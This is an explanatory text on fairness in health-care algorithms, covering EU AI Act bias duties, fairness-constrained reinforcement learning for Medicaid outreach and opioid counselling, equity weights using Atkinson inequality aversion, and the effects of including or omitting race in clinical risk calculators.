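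The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

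Ceccon and colleagues point out that European rules on AI also leave undefined how to check for bias. They add that legislation and standards treat the representation of groups in the data as central, although label bias did more damage in their experiments. A provider could therefore assemble a dataset with the right proportions of women, older people and ethnic minorities, and still train on a label that was wrong for all of them. To make the duty more concrete, they propose a "Data Bias Profile", a set of measurements that would accompany a dataset and report the strength of each kind of bias. They describe it as a proof of concept. The profile requires no outside information, which makes it easy to apply, but an audit of need still requires some evidence from outside the label.

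Hospitals can act before regulators do. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that the leaders who buy and deploy these tools have the most direct leverage over them, and provides a pre-purchase equity checklist and sample contract clauses. A useful clause would require the vendor to state exactly what its model predicts and let the hospital compare the scores with its own measure of need. Runquist notes that the evidence on racial bias is most extensive for Black patients, so a hospital auditing a score for other groups will have fewer earlier studies to draw on.

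## Changing the objective: constraints, equity weights and race as an input

A health service that could measure benefit perfectly would still have to decide how to share it. Suppose one way of spending its budget gives 10 QALYs to a well-served group and 2 to an under-served one, while another gives 5 to each. A system that maximises total QALYs chooses the first, and better data would not change its choice, because the objective does not depend on who gains.

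Developers can limit differences between groups, or give more weight to gains for people in worse health. They can also add race to the predictors or remove it, which changes who ranks highest but leaves the objective unchanged.

### Limiting the differences between groups

A fairness constraint keeps the reward and rules out some of the policies that could earn it. For groups A and B, the problem becomes

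maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to |m_A − m_B| ≤ δ,

where the rewards r and the discount factor γ are the same as before. The developers choose m, the quantity that should be similar in both groups, such as the share of patients who get a place on a programme. They also choose δ, the largest gap they will accept.

If the health service above required the two groups' gains to differ by no more than 2 QALYs, it would have to choose the second option, and the total would fall from 12 to 10. That loss may be acceptable. But if the only alternative to the first option gave each group 1 QALY, the service would have to choose that alternative, and both groups would be worse off. This is the "levelling down" objection to equality. Setting a minimum gain for the under-served group avoids it, because a minimum never requires anyone else to lose.

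Equal rates of care can also harm the group they are meant to protect. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lung cancer screening, which one risk tool recommends when a person's risk is above 2 per cent. In data from a large screening trial, 74 per cent of Black people were above that threshold, compared with 62 per cent of White, 36 per cent of Hispanic and 35 per cent of Asian people. To screen 62 per cent of every group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to about 2.6 per cent for Black people and lower it to 1.2 per cent for Hispanic and Asian people. Some Black people would then miss a scan likely to help them, and some Hispanic and Asian people would get one likely to do more harm than good.

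This is a strong argument against strict equality, but a weaker one against a minimum. One proposal that Coots and colleagues criticise would screen minorities at least as often as White people, so it would not require cuts in screening for Black people. Their argument also assumes that the risk estimates are right. If a tool understated one group's risk, a lower threshold for that group could correct the error.

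#### Outreach to Medicaid members

Waymark is a company that coordinates care for people on Medicaid. Its staff decide each week whom to contact, and whether to send a text, arrange a home visit or involve a doctor. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*, who all work for Waymark, developed a system called FG-FARL to recommend these actions. It works in three steps:

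1. Estimate the risk that a member will soon have an adverse event, given the member's current state.
2. Set a cut-off for each group, and count a state as "safe" if its estimated risk is below the cut-off.
3. Train a policy to imitate what staff did in the safe states, choosing among nine actions.

The constraint applies in the second step. In "coverage" mode, the cut-offs classify the same share of each group's states as safe. In "harm" mode, each group gets the highest cut-off that keeps the rate of adverse events in its safe states below a cap.

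Neither mode equalises the help that members receive. "Safe" means that a member is at low risk, not that an action would be good for them. A sicker group needs a higher cut-off to reach the same coverage, but its members may still get fewer visits or benefit less from them. Waymark could also block recommendations in unsafe states, but the members most likely to end up in hospital would then get none from the system.

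In coverage mode, the method classed between 87.5 and 88.1 per cent of each racial group's states as safe, so it equalised coverage as designed. The harm cap had very little effect. The researchers set it 2 percentage points above the adverse event rate among states classed as safe under a single cut-off, which was about 1.1 per cent. The resulting cap of about 3.1 per cent was well above the overall adverse event rate, so more than 99 per cent of states passed.

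The estimated value of the policy was −0.1659 whether it used group cut-offs, used a single cut-off or simply imitated staff. Basu and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because adverse events are rare and their evaluation used few facts about each member. The policies also hardly distinguish between members. The largest coefficient in the one policy for which they list coefficients is 0.004, so a member's age or history barely changes the recommendation. The results therefore can't show whether fairness would reduce total benefit in a system that did tailor its advice to each member.

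The reward is negative after an adverse event and zero otherwise. A companion paper, *Hybrid Adaptive Conformal Offline Reinforcement Learning for Fair Population Health Management* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2025), defines an adverse event as an unplanned use of care, such as an emergency visit or a hospital admission. Preventing these events is a reasonable aim for the service, and they are a closer measure of health than total spending. But the reward is also zero, its highest value, when someone stays at home with an untreated illness.

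In the companion data, covering 168,126 patients, Black members had an average total reward of −0.150 and White members −0.177. The difference may be because Black members had fewer emergencies, were less likely to go to hospital when they had one, or were followed for less time. Even the size of the difference is uncertain, because the racial categories add up to about 266,000 people, far more than the number of patients. If Black members do avoid hospital when they need it, FG-FARL would treat their missing visits as good outcomes in either mode. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the method "cannot repair upstream data bias".

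#### The same decision in a different group

Counterfactual fairness constrains individual decisions by requiring that a patient would have had the same chance of each treatment if they had belonged to another group. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to a series of decisions, holding the patient's earlier treatments fixed.

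Their data come from 207 patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week for 12 weeks, a learning system had given each patient a short recorded call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor. The system used patients' own reports of pain and opioid use. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, so a system that relied on such reports might give them too little counselling.

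Their method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of the other group:

estimated report = actual report − own group's average + other group's average.

Suppose Hispanic patients report an average pain of 4.5 and other patients 5.5. The method calculates that a Hispanic patient who reports 4 would have reported 5 as a non-Hispanic patient, and that a non-Hispanic patient who reports 5 would have reported 4 as a Hispanic patient. The policy receives the pair 4 and 5 for both patients, so it must treat them alike. In later weeks, the method also uses the previous week's reports and the call the patient received.

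The results for ethnicity were:

| Policy | Decisions that would change with ethnicity | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 39% | 56.87 |
| Leaves ethnicity out | 21% | 57.00 |
| Counterfactually fair | 16% | 56.93 |
| Random | 0% | 56.54 |

Leaving ethnicity out produced most of the improvement. Leaving sex out cut the share of decisions that would change with a patient's sex from 61 to 8 per cent, and the new method reached 7. The method lowered estimated value only slightly, but random calls scored within 1 per cent of every other policy, so there was little value to lose. The shares of decisions that would change come from a model of how patients would have answered, since nobody can observe the same person in two ethnic groups.

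Whether the adjustment helps depends on why the groups differ. If Hispanic patients have the same pain as other patients but report less of it, adding a point corrects for the underreporting. But the method also removes real differences. If poor past care has left one group with an average severity of 6, while another group averages 4, the typical patient in each group would get the same priority, although one is much sicker.

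A policy can also be counterfactually fair while maximising the wrong reward, because the guarantee depends only on the information the policy uses. Here the reward was 7 minus a patient's self-reported score for opioid risk. Wang and colleagues adjust it for average differences between groups, but that would not correct every error. For example, if people became more reluctant to admit misuse after talking to a counsellor, the reward would rise even if their actual risk had not changed.

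### Giving extra weight to people in worse health

Equity weights make a gain count for more when it goes to people who have less health. They do not require equal results, because a large enough gain for healthier people can still outweigh one for people in worse health.

Health economists use distributional cost-effectiveness analysis to assess how an option would affect both total health and its distribution between groups. They estimate each group's lifetime health in QALYs, add what the group would gain from the option, and subtract what it would lose because the money was no longer available for other care.

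Kowal, Ng and colleagues, in *Estimating the US Baseline Distribution of Health Inequalities*, provide baseline figures for the US. Quality-adjusted life expectancy at birth is 64.3 years in the fifth of counties with the least social vulnerability and 61.1 in the fifth with the most. The differences are much larger when they also divide people by race. Asian and Pacific Islander people in the least vulnerable counties can expect 18.0 more QALYs than American Indian and Alaska Native people in the most vulnerable ones.

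#### How aversion to inequality changes the choice

A common way to score a distribution uses a parameter named after the economist Anthony Atkinson. For two groups with population shares p_A and p_B and lifetime health h_A and h_B, the score is

h* = [p_A × h_A^(1−ε) + p_B × h_B^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)).

If everyone had h* QALYs, society would consider the result as good as the actual, unequal distribution. The parameter ε expresses how much society dislikes inequality. At zero, h* is simply the average. As ε rises, h* moves towards the health of the worse-off group. (At exactly 1 the formula is undefined, and analysts use the geometric mean.)

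Take two groups of equal size, with the 64.3 and 61.1 QALYs of the least and most vulnerable counties. Option 1 adds 0.30 QALYs per person to the better-off group and 0.10 to the worse-off group. Option 2 adds 0.10 and 0.25. The scores are:

| Inequality aversion (ε) | Option 1 | Option 2 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.900 | 62.875 | Option 1 |
| 5 | 62.785 | 62.783 | Option 1 |
| 10 | 62.673 | 62.692 | Option 2 |

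The preference changes when ε is about 5.6. At that point, a QALY for the worse-off group counts about a third more than one for the better-off group. Choosing option 2 reduces average health by 0.025 QALYs, or about nine days of healthy life per person. Unlike a limit on the gap, this formula never favours levelling down, because h* rises whenever anyone's health improves and nobody's gets worse.

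The answer also depends on how analysts divide the population. If the two groups had 70 and 52 QALYs, a gap as large as the widest that Kowal and colleagues found, option 2 would be the better choice with ε just under 1. An official who compared only counties would need a much stronger dislike of inequality to choose option 2.

#### What weights can and cannot correct

Equity weights could offset the penalty that QALYs impose on people from under-served places. In the earlier example of two 50-year-olds with a deadly infection, saving one yielded 25.5 QALYs and saving the other 21.6. Weighting the second patient's QALYs by 1.18 would make the two equal. With the county figures above, that weight corresponds to an ε slightly above 3.

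Equity weights affect treatment choices only when patients compete for limited resources, because multiplying all of one patient's rewards by 1.18 does not change which treatment is best for that patient. In a system like Chen and Marrero's, which chooses blood pressure drugs for one person at a time, the weights would make no difference unless the drugs or the budget were limited.

Equity weights are also a poor remedy for a wrong estimate. In the records, a drug saved 20 of every 100 rural patients because they had always been treated late, but it could save 40 if given promptly. A weight of 2 would restore the tie with city patients. But if the drug could save only 20 rural patients per 100 even when given promptly, the same weight would treat 20 rural lives as equal to 40 city lives. The hospital should correct the estimate first, then decide whether to favour rural patients.

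ε expresses a judgement about fairness, so health data can't determine it. Researchers could ask the public how much total health they would give up for a more equal distribution, but people may answer differently when the question is about race, income or region. A hospital that picks its own weights is making a political decision with little public scrutiny. It can at least publish the value of ε at which its preferred option changes, so that others can see how much the result depends on the choice.

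### Omitting race from a colon cancer algorithm

Some patients have chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery to reduce the chance that the cancer comes back. In *Evaluating Long-Term Health Disparity Impacts of Clinical Algorithms* (2026), Khor, Basu and colleagues simulated what would happen if an algorithm chose who gets this chemotherapy. They used the records of 4,839 patients with stage II or III colon cancer in a large Southern California health system.

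Khor (2024) describes an earlier version of the study in *Incorporating Equity into Healthcare Decision Making Around New Technologies*. The algorithm is an existing calculator that predicts death within five years from age, sex, tumour stage, tumour grade and race. In the simulation, everyone with a predicted risk above 15 per cent received chemotherapy. To omit race, Khor set its coefficient to zero, which gave every patient the score of an otherwise identical White patient.

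The results over 30 years were:

| Group | Treated now | Treated, race included | Treated, race omitted | QALYs now | QALYs, race included | QALYs, race omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 49.1% | 78.9% | 65.7% | 8.13 | 8.29 | 8.22 |
| White | 46.3% | 71.4% | 71.4% | 7.99 | 8.07 | 8.07 |
| Hispanic | 56.3% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 9.78 | 9.74 | 9.76 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 54.6% | 58.4% | 66.5% | 9.68 | 9.64 | 9.71 |

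With race included, the algorithm raised average health by 0.048 QALYs at a cost of $3,221 per patient, or about $67,000 per QALY. It also narrowed the racial gap by 0.20 QALYs. Omitting race hardly changed average health or cost, but the share of Black patients who received treatment fell by 13.2 percentage points, and Black patients lost an average of 0.07 QALYs, about 26 days of healthy life. This widened the gap by 0.13 QALYs, and the gap also widened in 94 per cent of the runs in which the researchers varied their assumptions.

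#### Recurrences missing from the records

The simulation had to account for bias in its own data. The health system's records showed that a cancer had returned only if the patient received care for it, such as a scan, surgery or a hospice referral. If a patient gets no care for a year after a cancer returns, the recurrence appears in the records a year late, and if the patient never gets care, it does not appear at all. In earlier work, the researchers had found that the records captured recurrences unevenly across racial groups.

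Khor and colleagues therefore added a hidden stage to their model. When a simulated patient's cancer returns, the patient first enters "non-recorded recurrence" and may later move to "recorded recurrence" or die. To estimate the delay before a recurrence is recorded, the researchers read the clinical notes of more than 300 randomly chosen patients and compared the true date of each recurrence with the recorded one. They let the delay vary with race, age, illness and neighbourhood income. They then adjusted the rate of hidden recurrences until the model reproduced 65 figures from the records, including yearly disease-free survival for each racial group.

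This is a thoughtful use of a small audit because it corrects the simulation without assuming that every recurrence was recorded. But the notes contained only 150 recurrences, including 47 in Black patients and nine in Asian or Pacific Islander patients. The estimated delay for Asian or Pacific Islander patients is therefore weak, and the gap the study measures depends on that estimate.

#### Which gap, and who pays to close it

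The researchers defined the gap as Asian or Pacific Islander patients' QALYs minus Black patients', because those groups have the longest and shortest life expectancies of the four nationally. Among the study's patients, however, White people had the fewest QALYs, probably in part because they were the oldest. Omitting race would widen the gap between Hispanic patients, who had the most QALYs, and White patients by only about 0.01.

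The gap narrowed by 0.20 QALYs, of which 0.16 came from better health among Black patients and about 0.04 from slightly worse health among Asian or Pacific Islander patients. Hispanic patients lost 0.03 QALYs. The calculator puts everyone who is neither Black nor White into a single "other" category, which lowers their predicted risk and keeps some of them from treatment.

Black patients gained under both versions compared with current practice, but they gained less when race was omitted.

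Changing the threshold for chemotherapy might recover much of what Black patients lose. If 13.2 per cent of them miss chemotherapy and the whole group loses 0.07 QALYs on average, those who miss it lose about half a QALY each on average. Lowering the threshold for everyone could get them treated without using race as an input, though it would also expose more patients to the side effects and cost of chemotherapy.

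All these figures assume that doctors and patients always follow the algorithm and that chemotherapy reduces every patient's risk by the same proportion. The calculator predicts only modestly well, with an AUC of 0.644 in an external test. If worse care after surgery caused some of Black patients' extra deaths, the race coefficient would include the effect of that care. Including it helps Black patients here only because a higher predicted risk leads to treatment.

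### How much race improves decisions

Including race as an input can make a model's predictions noticeably more accurate while changing few decisions. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. They assumed that the models with race were right, then averaged over race to create versions without it. The versions without race underestimated Black people's risk of cardiovascular disease and lung cancer, and overestimated Asian people's risk of breast and lung cancer.

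Even so, at least 95 per cent of people got the same recommendation from both versions. The researchers valued the benefit of a correct intervention at 1. On this scale, including race added 2.0 per 10,000 people for cardiovascular disease, 0.49 for breast cancer and 1.76 for lung cancer. The cardiovascular gain equals the benefit of correctly treating two more people in every 10,000. No racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 for any of the three diseases.

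The gains from including race are small because doctors set the treatment threshold where the expected benefit just equals the costs and side effects. For statins, which lower cholesterol, that threshold is a cardiovascular risk of 7.5 per cent. A person whose true risk is 8.5 per cent would gain 0.085 − 0.075, or 0.01, from treatment. If a model without race estimates that person's risk at 7 per cent and the doctor does not offer a statin, the person loses only that 0.01.

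Rationing removes this protection. Suppose there were only enough statins for people with a risk above 12 per cent. Someone with a true risk of 13 per cent and a score of 11 per cent would miss a gain of 0.055, more than five times as much. Coots and colleagues estimate that including race under this limit would add about 80 per 10,000 for Black people. The case for race as an input is therefore strongest when treating one patient means refusing another, which was not the kind of decision Khor's algorithm made.

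Khor and colleagues' results only partly fit this pattern. Omitting race had almost no effect on average health, as in the other three diseases, but it greatly reduced the health of the Black patients who lost treatment. This suggests that, at least in the simulation, chemotherapy is still worthwhile at some risks below 15 per cent.

Coots and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply when the label is biased. Including race helps a model predict the label, so if the label understates illness in Black patients, the model can reproduce that error more exactly. This happened when Mhasawade and colleagues added race to a model of spending.

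### Objections to race as an input

Race-based scores may encourage doctors and patients to think of race as a biological cause of disease. Khor also lists racial profiling and patients' distrust as possible harms. A count of QALYs includes none of these harms. Patients who learn that a computer recommended less treatment because of their race may not return for care, regardless of the score's average effect on people like them.

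A race coefficient can also reflect unequal access to care. A heart failure score from the American Heart Association predicts a lower risk of dying in hospital for Black patients, because they died less often in the data used to build it. Coots and colleagues suggest that this may reflect who was admitted to cardiology. Patients who already saw a cardiologist at the hospital were more likely to be admitted to its cardiology service, and Black patients were less likely to have seen one. The Black patients who were admitted there may therefore have had unusually good access to care. At a hospital that serves mostly poor patients, the same coefficient could understate Black patients' risk and make them less likely to receive intensive care.

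Scores can also influence the outcomes they predict. A calculator for women considering a vaginal birth after a caesarean section predicted a lower chance of success for Black and Hispanic women than for White women. Critics argued that these lower predictions led doctors to counsel Black and Hispanic women differently. Its developers later produced a version without race that was about as accurate overall, though they did not report its accuracy for each racial group.

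Racial coefficients, cut-offs and equity weights also face a legal objection in the US because they all use a patient's race openly. Section 1557's duty to look for discrimination covers decision tools that use race as an input, and Title VI still bans intentional discrimination, although disparate-impact liability under it has ended. A hospital that uses race to correct a disparity could therefore face more legal risk than one that leaves the disparity in place, but it is uncertain how a court would treat a corrective use.

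Weights based on where people live would avoid classifying anyone by race, but they would miss much of the inequality. In Kowal and colleagues' figures, the gap between the most and least vulnerable counties is 3.2 QALYs, compared with 18.0 between the best-off and worst-off groups defined by race and county together.

Developers can sometimes replace race with more direct measures of what it stands in for. The American Heart Association's newer cardiovascular equations, called PREVENT, leave out race and can instead use a measure of deprivation in the patient's postal area. Their developers report that the predictions are suitably calibrated for Black people. Kidney specialists similarly replaced the race coefficient in one eGFR equation with a second blood marker.

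Such changes still affect groups unequally. PREVENT would make about 17 million fewer US adults eligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, and would affect a larger share of Black than White adults. Coots and colleagues think many of these people would lose little, because the older equations overestimated risk in every racial group and those who lose eligibility are likely to be near the threshold. Khor's simulation can't show how a redesigned colon cancer calculator would perform, because it switched off the race coefficient without refitting the model with other measures in its place.
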